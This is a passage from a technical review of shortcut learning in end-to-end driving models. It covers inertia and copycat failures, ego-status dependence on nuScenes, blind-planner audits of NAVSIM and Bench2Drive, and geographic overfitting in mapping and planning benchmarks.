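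The experiment gives good evidence that more recordings of the same town can increase inertia failures, but much weaker evidence that 10 hours is enough. All the networks above began with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers trained from random weights instead, inertia failures still rose with more data, but 100 hours gave the highest success rates in most conditions. Those rates were still below the best results with pre-training.

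Results also depend on the random seed. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times and estimated how much its success rate varied. In dense traffic, the estimate was 42% without ImageNet weights and 38% with them; on empty streets, it was 23% without them and 4% with them. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one tended to hit other vehicles and the other often stopped when there was no danger. A difference of a few points between single training runs in dense traffic therefore means little.

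### Making the network see its own speed

Wen and colleagues found that removing the speed input, the obvious fix for inertia, can make driving much worse. Codevilla and colleagues kept the input and added a second branch to the network, which had to estimate the car's speed from the camera image alone. This branch shared its visual features with the control branch, so training pushed those features to include cues to how fast a car should be going, such as free road ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light. The control branch could then use these cues and depend less on the speed input.

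With 10 hours of data, the extra branch raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but made almost no difference in regular traffic (54% and 56%). In the training town and weather, it helped most in dense traffic, where success rose from 28% to 42%. Even with the branch, some cars stopped and never restarted.

The gain depends on a network large enough to learn the visual cues. Codevilla and colleagues also trained an older network with eight convolutional layers on the new recordings. It mainly fitted the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights. A 34-layer network did much better, but a 50-layer network did worse than the 34-layer one.

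Another early remedy tried to select the causes of speed explicitly. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) compressed a bird's-eye image of the CARLA scene into 128 numbers and kept only those whose past values improved a forecast of the expert's speed, a test called Granger causality. Two numbers passed, and a small network used them to set the speed. The paper reports over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. Both measures matter because a car that simply applies more throttle will get stuck less often but crash more. Granger causality identifies true causes only when the data includes every relevant variable, so a brake light could pass the test if the 128 numbers represented pedestrians poorly.

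### The copycat problem

A network with the copycat problem infers its previous action from successive observations and repeats it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* tested for this in six simulated robots by training a separate predictor to guess each action from the nine before it. For Hopper, one of the six, the predictor's squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on those of an imitator trained on pairs of successive observations, so the imitator's actions were more repetitive than the expert's. The same was true of the other five robots, and the imitator's reward tended to be lower when the gap between the two errors was larger. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move, like the car at the green light.

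The paper's remedy is adversarial training, in which two networks pursue opposite goals. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ uses them to choose the action $a_t$. A third network, $D$, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the same features. Leaving out one further term, training solves

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

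where $\mathcal{L}$ is prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The encoder gains when the decoder imitates well and when $D$ fails. $D$ also receives the correct current action. Successive actions are usually similar, so erasing everything about the previous one would also erase most of what the decoder needs to choose the next. Once $D$ already knows $a_t$, the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common, and removes only the rest. The omitted term penalises the encoder for passing on more information than necessary.

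Average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper (the expert scored 1,780), from 592 to 1,296 for a walking robot (expert 2,428) and from 820 to 1,250 for a running robot (expert 1,336). A humanoid robot barely improved, from 565 to 671 (expert 4,963). For Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward even though it made imitation worse, raising the error on held-out expert actions about tenfold.

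These robots supplied a short list of joint positions, and the paper concedes that its gains on camera images were not yet significant. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposes a method for images that splits the network in two. One branch sees the current image and six earlier ones, and learns to predict the change in the expert's action:

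$$r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

In the CARLA recordings, the squared change in action is below 0.001 in 69% of frames. A constant guess of "no change" is nearly correct on those frames and doesn't require the previous action. To do better, the first branch has to find cues that predict a change, such as a light turning green. The second branch receives the current image and the first branch's features, and chooses the action. A barrier in training prevents the second branch from changing those features to encode the previous action.

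The paper compared this method with several others on NoCrash, without giving any of them the car's speed. The table gives the average number of successful drives out of 100 (25 routes, each in four kinds of weather) in dense traffic in the training town.

| Training method | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Current and six earlier images | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
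| The same, with random deletion of earlier images | 35.6 ± 3.5 |
| The same, with extra weight on frames where the action changes | 41.9 ± 6.2 |
| The same, with expert corrections (DAgger) | 42.7 ± 5.7 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 ± 2.3 |

The first two rows show the opposite of the Grand Theft Auto result. Adding history more than doubled the number of successful drives, because a single image without a speed reading cannot show how fast the car or anything around it is moving. Although history improved driving overall, it also caused a copycat problem, in which the network often stopped for an obstacle and failed to restart.

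The paper also tested the copying directly by altering the history at moments when the car was moving and the network chose to keep driving. It replaced the six earlier images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The road ahead was the same, so the network should still have chosen to drive. The ordinary network with history switched to stopping in 40.9% of these cases, compared with 23.0% with extra weight on frames where the action changes and 16.2% with residual action prediction.

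One of the paper's control experiments complicates its explanation. The researchers trained the history branch to predict the previous action itself, so the branch presumably carried plenty of information about that action. The car still completed 47.0 drives, 13 more than the ordinary network with history. Much of the gain may therefore come from splitting the network in two, and a smaller part from removing past actions.

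### Steering towards the next navigation point

A car must know where to go, and many later CARLA models receive navigation instructions as target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, suspected that these points explained how the models completed long routes after learning from fixed recordings without examples of recovery. Small steering errors should have accumulated on such routes.

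TransFuser was trained in two versions, one with target points and one with simple commands such as "turn right", which, unlike target points, don't indicate where the lane is. Both were tested on 16 routes in two towns left out of the training data, and the results are averages over three training runs per version, each evaluated three times. With commands, the car completed 56% of the route on average and strayed from it 0.86 times per kilometre. With target points, it completed 84% and never strayed. The driving score rose less, from 32 to 39.

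To see why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The models with target points planned a path straight to the nearest one. The expert's recorded path always passes through these points, so steering toward them fits the data. Doing so brings the car back to the middle of its lane and corrects the accumulated error when the point is close. But when the point is far away, beyond a bend, the car cuts across the corner and into the oncoming lane.

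The same thing happened in AIM, a simpler model that uses a camera but no lidar. Target points raised its route completion from 50% to 86% and eliminated deviations. But its driving score barely changed (27 with commands, 26 with target points) because extra infractions offset the gain.

Jaeger and colleagues reduced the corner-cutting without removing the points. TransFuser detected the road accurately, but it averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where the road was. They replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism, which lets the planner use features from particular places. Collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, which taught the model to recover from steering errors, reduced them further to 0.10. This suggests that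 the network had relied on the points partly because its design made the road's location hard to use.

The shortcut is also more dangerous outside CARLA. The simulator places every target point accurately in the lane, but on a real car their placement depends on the car's map and its estimate of its own position. If an error in either puts a point half a lane too far left, the car could steer left.

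### Too much detail in the bird's-eye view

Averaging away the scene's layout hurt TransFuser, but giving a planner full spatial detail can also hurt. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns six camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell holds learned features for one patch of ground around the car. Developers often favour fine grids because they improve object detection.

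Holtz and colleagues used two methods to limit the information available to the planner. They hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side, and merged square blocks of cells into single units. They tested each version on Bench2Drive.

| What the planner could use | Success rate | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 100 × 100 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Same network, sides hidden only during the test | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
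| Sides hidden in training and test, 100 × 60 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Blocks of 2 × 2 merged, 50 × 30 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Blocks of 4 × 4 merged, 25 × 15 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Blocks of 5 × 5 merged, 20 × 12 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The second row is the cleanest comparison because both tests used the same trained network. Hiding cells from that network raised its success rate by five points, so some of its failures came from information at the edges of the view. The best compression added 21 points to the full grid's success rate but hardly changed the open-loop error, so a developer who checked only that error would have seen no reason to prefer the compression.

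The planner did best when its coarse grid was compressed from a detailed one. When Holtz and colleagues instead built a 25 by 25 grid directly from the cameras, the success rate was only 40.4%, so a coarse view is not better in itself.

Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised visual landmarks and was using them to choose actions. Their maps of its attention show sharp peaks on distant, hidden or irrelevant cells, and in one case the car ran a red light even though the planner was attending strongly to the light. This pattern fits memorisation, but they also mention that this type of network struggles to find relevant information in long inputs, which alone could produce the stray attention. Bench2Drive can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests in the training towns.

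The effect was much smaller on real images. On NAVSIM, the model scored 86.6 points with both forms of compression, 85.9 when the sides were not hidden and 85.6 when the blocks were not merged. But NAVSIM uses only one plan per scene, so small errors have little chance to build up.

### Speed and history in a 2026 model

BevAD, the study's final model, keeps both inputs that caused trouble in the early experiments. It receives the car's current speed as a number, along with the navigation command. It also combines bird's-eye-view features from the previous moment with the new ones, which gives it a short visual memory. With compression, a planner that can represent several possible futures, and a larger training set, it completed 72.7% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

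BevAD ran red lights in 19% of its unsuccessful drives. In one example, the car waited for pedestrians to cross and then drove off while the light was still red. Holtz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of causal confusion, since the model seems to have learned to go when the pedestrians leave. BevAD also ignored some commands to change lane and left multi-lane roads at the wrong exit. Holtz and colleagues suggest that target points would help but would make the model depend on accurate maps, a problem Jaeger and colleagues had warned about.

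The BevAD experiments varied the grid, the planner and the training data, but always kept the speed input and the visual memory. It is therefore unknown how many of BevAD's remaining failures come from those two inputs.

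## What models score on driving benchmarks without seeing the traffic

In a benchmark audit, researchers withhold information that safe driving requires and measure how much the score drops. If a planner without cameras scores about as well as the best camera-based models, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a model has responded to traffic. The camera-based models may still use their cameras well in ways the score doesn't reflect. To show that a particular model relies on a shortcut instead of its camera input, researchers have to change that model's inputs after training. Both kinds of experiment have been done on nuScenes.

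### A planner with no cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, that uses no camera or lidar data. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a camera-based model that also detects objects, maps lanes and predicts how other vehicles will move.

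The past positions alone gave an error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 m, adding speed to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command contains part of the answer because it is derived from the path that the network has to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds.

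Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to using the past positions as input because a human driver, not the model, produced them. They trained a version without them, Ego-MLP, which receives only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. They also scored every model with the same code. Research groups had been averaging errors differently, and according to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), the average error of the camera-based model UniAD is 1.03 m under one convention and 0.69 m under another.

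Li and colleagues obtained these averages over the next three seconds:

| Planner | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
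| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

VAD and UniAD matched the blind planner's L2 error only when their planners also received ego status. Without it, they had a higher error than a rule that keeps the car driving straight at its current speed.

The composition of nuScenes explains much of this. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the data as straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. The navigation commands are even more imbalanced, with 5,309 of the 6,019 validation samples (88%) labeled "go straight".

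Collision rates are too coarse to separate the leading models. AD-MLP's 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% differ by only two or three samples out of 4,819. The usual collision check divides the ground into half-metre squares, and Zhai and colleagues found that it counts about 2% of the human drivers' safe paths as collisions. Li and colleagues used 10-centimetre squares to reduce these false alarms.

The kerb measure was added because neither standard score penalises a path that leaves the road. It is imperfect, since cars can legitimately cross some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes, but it does distinguish between planners, with Ego-MLP's paths crossing kerbs almost twice as often as UniAD's. The measure also exposed a flaw in UniAD's official software, which adjusts each finished path to avoid other road users. In a version of UniAD with an L2 error of 0.66 m, this adjustment reduced collisions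 from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Blanking VAD's cameras and changing its speed

Li and colleagues tested how VAD plans, which Ego-MLP's score does not show. They altered the inputs to the official VAD model that has ego status in its planner, without retraining it.

| Input to VAD | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
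| Simulated snow on the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

With blank images, VAD's object detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its planning error rose by only nine centimetres, to the level of UniAD's error with working cameras. Changing the reported speed had a far larger effect, with an average error of 208 metres when it was set to 100 metres per second.

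VAD's errors are almost equal when the reported speed is half or one and a half times the true speed, and each is about half the error when the reported speed is zero. This would happen if VAD planned a distance proportional to the reported speed. A reported speed of zero produced nearly stationary paths, which is also why kerb crossings fell.

A large response to a false speed is weak evidence of a shortcut on its own, because any competent planner needs the car's speed, and a car that really was stationary could not cover much ground in the next second. Removing the images changed little, which is stronger evidence, but that result is an average over a dataset where most frames require no change of course. A model that used its cameras only for bends and obstacles would also score almost as well on average without them. Kerb crossings did rise by half, which suggests that the cameras affected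 some of VAD's plans. The test supports the conclusion that VAD plans most nuScenes frames from ego status, but it can't show what VAD would do if a car stopped in front of it.

A further experiment suggests that ego status can suppress visual learning. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner with and without ego status. The version with ego status converged much faster, but its strongest features clustered around the car and often behind it, while those of the other version concentrated on the area ahead. The researchers concluded that the version with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

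### Can a different design remove the dependence?

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the network's design more than the data. In VAD and similar models, ego status enters while the network is still building its bird's-eye view of the scene, so the planner can use it and bypass everything else. In their own version of VAD, setting the speed input to zero raised the L2 error from 0.61 to 5.54 m.

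Their alternative, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from a bird's-eye view built without ego status and another that plans from a view that includes it. A further module combines the two according to the scene. Tang and colleagues report that this makes the model markedly more resilient to a false speed. At a false speed of 100 metres per second, its error was 5.06 m, against VAD's 14.93 m. But at a false speed of zero, AdaptiveAD's error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 m, or about 770%, a proportional increase nearly as large as VAD's.

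Setting the speed reading to zero also lowered scores on two newer benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. On NAVSIM, VAD's score fell from 81.2 to 51.5 and AdaptiveAD's from 86.4 to 61.4. On Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop, VAD's driving score fell from 44.4 to 14.6 and AdaptiveAD's from 49.5 to 19.9, a loss of about 30 points for each. AdaptiveAD scored higher than VAD with or without the false reading, but its two-branch design did not make it less dependent on speed in closed loop.

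### Newer models that combine vision and language

Many recent planners are vision-language-action models, which adapt a model trained on images and text to produce driving paths. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Impromptu-VLA, which receives a front camera image and a text description of the car's ego status and last three seconds of motion. Removing the image raised the model's L2 error on nuScenes by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 m.

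The same model lost more in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator for safety tests, where its safety score fell by 14.6% without images. In one scenario with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, the model slowed down with images and drove on without them. The 14.6% drop is a poor measure of how much the cameras matter there, because the model collided in 76.6% of scenarios even with images, so its score had little room to fall. Cutting the image resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than removing the images did, which indicates that the model was not ignoring them.

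In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, on 120 recorded clips. They removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved, both along the road and sideways. Removing the motion history shifted the path along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways movement, so the cameras had much more influence on steering than on how far the car went. On another 120 clips of roadworks, crowds and unusual manoeuvres, the ratio for movement along the road was still about 12 to one.

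*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports masking tests on the same model and another called OpenREAD. The researchers inserted written reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model still had either its images or its motion history. Both studies therefore find that the planned path depends on vision and motion history, and hardly at all on the written reasoning. Cercola and colleagues add that the planned speed, which determines whether the car stops for something, depends mostly on motion history.

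### The case for open-loop scores

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing on nuScenes and blames its problems on the mix of test samples and the choice of measures. Open-loop tests are fast, which helps developers try many ideas, and on turns they still separate good models from bad ones. The paper splits the validation samples by driving command and reports L2 errors for VAD, UniAD and its own model, UAD, all without ego status in the planner.

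| Model | Straight (5,309) | Left (301) | Right (409) | All (6,019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.98 m | 1.48 m | 1.27 m | 1.03 m |
| VAD | 1.19 m | 1.47 m | 1.39 m | 1.22 m |
| UAD without turn training | 0.89 m | 1.55 m | 1.51 m | 0.97 m |
| UAD | 0.84 m | 1.39 m | 1.16 m | 0.90 m |

The last two rows show the effect of UAD's turn training, which rotates the bird's-eye view of each scene together with the correct path so that the network sees more directions of travel. It reduced the error on right turns by 35 centimetres but the overall error by only seven, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss most of the benefit.

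The collision rates on turns are less convincing. On left turns, UAD's 0.22% and UniAD's 0.55% correspond to about one and two samples out of 301. The comparison also doesn't include a planner without cameras, so it shows that these three models perform differently on turns, but not whether a planner that can't see the traffic would perform worse.

An experiment by Li and colleagues partly supports the defence. They trained their simple camera-based planner to map the road as well as plan. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight driving. Because most samples are straight driving, the overall rate got worse. The L2 error did not reflect the improvement on turns, where it rose slightly from 0.81 to 0.89 m. Choosing harder samples helps reveal such improvements, but the choice of measure matters too.

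### Redesigned benchmarks

The main response was to build harder tests, such as NAVSIM, which uses filtered scenes and a safety-based score, and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. Simple blind planners do badly on both. A small network given only ego status scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, compared with 83.4 for UniAD. On Bench2Drive, AD-MLP completes none of the 220 routes without an infraction.

A more elaborate scorer can still go wrong. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that with one combination of software versions, NAVSIM version 2.2 gave 79.6 points to a program that drives straight ahead and ignores all traffic, but only 74.0 to a replay of the human's own path. The error was in the calculation that estimates the car's velocity before simulating its movement. It could put the simulated car kilometres off the road, and it did this to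 the human's path too. Version 2 waives penalties for rules that the human also broke, so the program lost no points for leaving the road.

With a different motion calculation, the human path scored 88.9 and the blind program 13.3. In a smaller test, replacing only the faulty numerical routine put the blind programs back at the bottom. The routine had distorted the scores, and no model had learned a shortcut. The error would have been hard to notice without a blind program for comparison, which is a good reason to include one in any benchmark.

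### Driving from memories of the same place

Ego status doesn't describe the road, so a planner limited to it fails as soon as the lane bends. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) therefore also gives a blind planner information about what the place looked like on other days. The planner, MemoryDrivoR, can use this to infer where the lanes and crossings are and whether a street tends to be busy, but not where other road users are now.

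They started from DrivoR, a camera-based planner. An image encoder condenses DrivoR's camera images into 64 sets of numbers, called tokens. Its planner then proposes several paths, scores them and picks the best. MemoryDrivoR replaces the tokens from the current images in four steps:

1. The researchers run the image encoder over the training drives and store each frame's tokens with the car's position and heading at that moment.
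2. During a test, the system looks up the car's current position and retrieves up to ten stored frames from within 20 metres, with no more than one from each earlier drive.
3. It adds the location of each memory relative to the car. If $T_m$ and $T_t$ describe the position and heading of the memory and of the car on the map, the relative position is $T_{m \to t} = T_t^{-1} T_m$. A memory might, for example, come from six metres ahead and one metre to the left.
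4. A small network compresses each memory from 64 tokens to eight and passes them to the planner, along with the car's ego status.

Most of the retrieved memories on NAVSIM came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They still contain traces of the traffic on those days, but the compression removes some of these traces. When Löwens and colleagues trained separate networks to reconstruct the scene from the tokens, average precision for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles fell from 10.9 to 7.9 after compression. For lanes and other map features, it fell only slightly, from 49.7 to 49.1.

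The study compared three versions of DrivoR: one with its cameras, one with memories in place of the cameras, and one with ego status only. The main tests were NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that render realistic camera views from reconstructed drives.

| Test | Cameras | Memory | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
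| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two cars using the same planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM version 1, memory recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that DrivoR loses without its cameras. MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1, higher than several published models that see the traffic, including DiffusionDrive at 88.0. With a single memory per scene, it scored 89.8. Replacing the memories with a detailed map reduced the score to 86.6, perhaps because a map does not record how crowded a street usually is.

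### Why a blind planner rarely crashes on NAVSIM

MemoryDrivoR could not see other vehicles, yet it scored 98.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 99.0 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to more cautious driving, especially where traffic is usually dense, and to how little time a slow car has to hit anything in four seconds. The caution also reduced its progress along the route, for which it scored 86.0 against 90.0 with cameras.

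The other reason is the car's recorded motion. In most of the inspected scenes where MemoryDrivoR stopped for a red light or before a crossing, the human driver had already started to brake. The planner got the braking from ego status and the crossing from memory, so it only had to continue braking. The acceleration reading in effect passed the human's perception to the planner, much as the dashboard brake light does in de Haan and colleagues' thought experiment.

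RealEngine provides the cleanest check of this explanation. On the same 14 scenes and over the same short horizon, MemoryDrivoR matched the camera version in open loop but fell 16 points behind in closed loop. In closed loop, the human's motion is available only for the first plan, and the ego status then comes from the planner's own driving. When the simulator added road users who were not in the original recording, MemoryDrivoR did worse than the version with no memory. Collisions accounted for most of the loss. These tests are small, with 21 scenes containing added road users and 28 containing two copies of the planner.

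Bench2Drive removes the head start because every route begins with the car standing still. Its routes also last much longer than four seconds, and MemoryDrivoR's collision record fell further behind the camera version's as the distance grew. MemoryDrivoR completed 9.5% of the 220 routes without an infraction, compared with 30.5% for the camera version. Its score dropped most where the right action depends on what someone else is doing. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 28.2, compared with 64.5 with cameras. On NAVSIM version 1, the gap was no larger than 2.7 points for any type of interaction.

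Some scenarios in Bench2Drive still reward fixed behaviour. MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes in which a vehicle joins the motorway ahead, because it had learned to slow down before the slip road whether or not another vehicle was there.

The size of the Bench2Drive gap depends on choices the researchers made. Both blind versions tended to choose paths on which the car never started moving, so the researchers made them select the path with the most expected progress. This raised MemoryDrivoR's driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. Their camera version of DrivoR also scored well below the best published models, such as SimLingo, which scores 85.9. A stronger camera-based planner would probably have widened the gap.

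HUGSIM looks like an exception, since replacing cameras with memory lowered scores by only four points even though its drives can last almost a minute. Löwens and colleagues point out that its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. They conclude that long drives are not enough, and that benchmarks also need added road users who force the planner to react. The ego-status column supports their conclusion, because cameras added only seven points on HUGSIM, so memory had little to replace.

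### From the benchmark to the model

These results don't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when its cameras are on. The researchers retrained MemoryDrivoR's planner to work from memories, so its score shows how well a model can do on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic, and they claim no more than that. DrivoR may brake for pedestrians it has seen and gain only two or three points by doing so. A test equivalent to the one on VAD would keep DrivoR's weights fixed, change the traffic in its images and check whether the planned path changes.

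The audit weakens some inferences from the leaderboard. A camera-based model that beats another by two points on NAVSIM may handle traffic better, or it may keep to the lane better and make more progress on an open road. MemoryDrivoR's success does not mean, however, that camera-based models have memorised the test locations. DrivoR's score did not fall when it was trained without those locations.

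## Whether models memorise the places they were trained on

Löwens and colleagues gave their blind planner a database of earlier visits to each place. Ordinary camera-based models have no such database, but during training their weights could store similar information, such as where the lanes run at a junction or which path the expert took through it. Geographic splits test for this scene overfitting.

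### Why ordinary splits share streets

Most driving datasets assign whole drives to either training or testing, so near-identical frames from the same drive don't appear in both. This is enough for a fair test of object detection, because a van parked on a street one month has usually gone by the next, but the buildings and kerbs remain. nuScenes covers only about 5 km², so its cars pass the same corners many times, and a split by drive or by date puts some of those passes in training and others in testing.

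Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how much training and test locations overlap. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 km² across six US cities, the share is 41.9%. They then created two kinds of geographic split. The "near" split separates neighbourhoods within the same cities and reduces the overlap to 1.1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. The "far" split holds out whole cities or districts.

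A model may score low in an unseen place because it relies on memory of the places it trained on, or because the unseen place is harder. *BEVDriver* (2025) describes a driving model trained without CARLA's Town 5. The model did worse there than its average over eight towns, but so did models that had trained in Town 5. A better test is to train two models on similar amounts of data, with the test streets in only one model's data, and compare them on the same scenes.

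### Mapping models that recall hidden roads

Online mapping models predict lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings from the car's current sensor readings. The usual score, mAP, is the average precision when a predicted line may lie up to 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from the true one. On nuScenes, the camera-based model MapTRv2 scored 72.7 with the original split and 26.2 with the near split. On Argoverse 2, where the original overlap was smaller, its score fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

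The near split also changes the test scenes, but two other findings suggest that models memorise places. With the original split, the model MapTR drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. It used only the current images, so it could not have got these details from earlier frames. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 with the near split. The extra frames improved mapping almost only on streets that were already in the training data.

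The ranking of models stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about design changed. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split but gave no significant improvement on the near split.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that this work and a similar study by Yuan and colleagues led mapping researchers to reset their benchmark results. Poh and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the near split to test SparseDrive, which detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its average planning error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. But its object detection score also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328, although remembering a street should help much less with finding the cars on it. The new test scenes may therefore be harder, or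 the training scenes less useful.

### Leaving Town 13 out of training

CARLA's official validation routes are all in Town 13. There are 20 of them, averaging 12.4 km and about 100 scenarios each. The ordinary driving score works badly at this length because it multiplies so many penalties together. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that TransFuser++, an improved TransFuser, raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10 when the researchers made it stop after 1.5 km. They proposed a normalised driving score instead:

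$$\text{NDS} = \text{RC} \times I, \qquad I = \prod_k p_k^{\,n_k/d}$$

RC is the percentage of the route completed, $p_k$ is the penalty factor for infractions of type $k$, $n_k$ is the number of those infractions, and $d$ is the distance driven in kilometres. Ten vehicle collisions in 10 km, at a factor of 0.6 each, would multiply the ordinary score by 0.006 but the normalised score by 0.6. For their published results, the researchers multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, which lowers the factor for a vehicle collision from 0.6 to 0.12. These harsher penalties keep the normalised scores in a similar range to the ordinary ones.

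Researchers have run this test on three models, both with and without Town 13 in the training data. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports the results for PlanT 2.0, and *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports those for TransFuser v6, a later version of TransFuser++.

| Model | Normalised score, with → without Town 13 | Route completed, with → without |
|---|---|---|
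| TransFuser++ | 4.94 → 2.12 | 69% → 50% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 → 13.4 | 91% → 83% |
| TransFuser v6 | 14.65 → 4.04 | 72% → 40% |

Each model lost more than half its score. PlanT 2.0's result is the most informative because the model is a privileged planner, so its decline cannot come from failing to recognise cars in unfamiliar streets.

These falls are weaker evidence that the models memorised places than they seem. Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town 13. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed it, they repeated data from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. This made the data less varied, which they name as a possible cause of the decline. For TransFuser++, Town 13 supplied 194,000 of 531,000 frames. The researchers had recorded those frames on short sections of the validation routes, so the model trained with Town 13 had trained on the test routes and their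 scenarios. It may have memorised how particular scenarios unfold as well as where the road goes.

The choice of score matters too. By the ordinary driving score, TransFuser++ did slightly better without Town 13 (1.08) than with it (0.96).

### Two tests without a decline

Löwens and colleagues ran similar tests on the camera-based version of DrivoR and found no decline in its scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM version 2 training data and tested only on Pittsburgh, the score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed Towns 11 and 13 from the Bench2Drive training data and tested on routes in those towns, the driving score rose from 61.0 to 61.2 and the success rate from 24.1% to 27.7%. By their count, each removal took away about a fifth of the training data. They concluded that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

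That conclusion is reasonable for a large effect, but the tests could easily have missed a small one. The Bench2Drive comparison covers about 55 routes, and the change in success rate amounts to two routes. The results also lack a measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

### A clean split of NAVSIM

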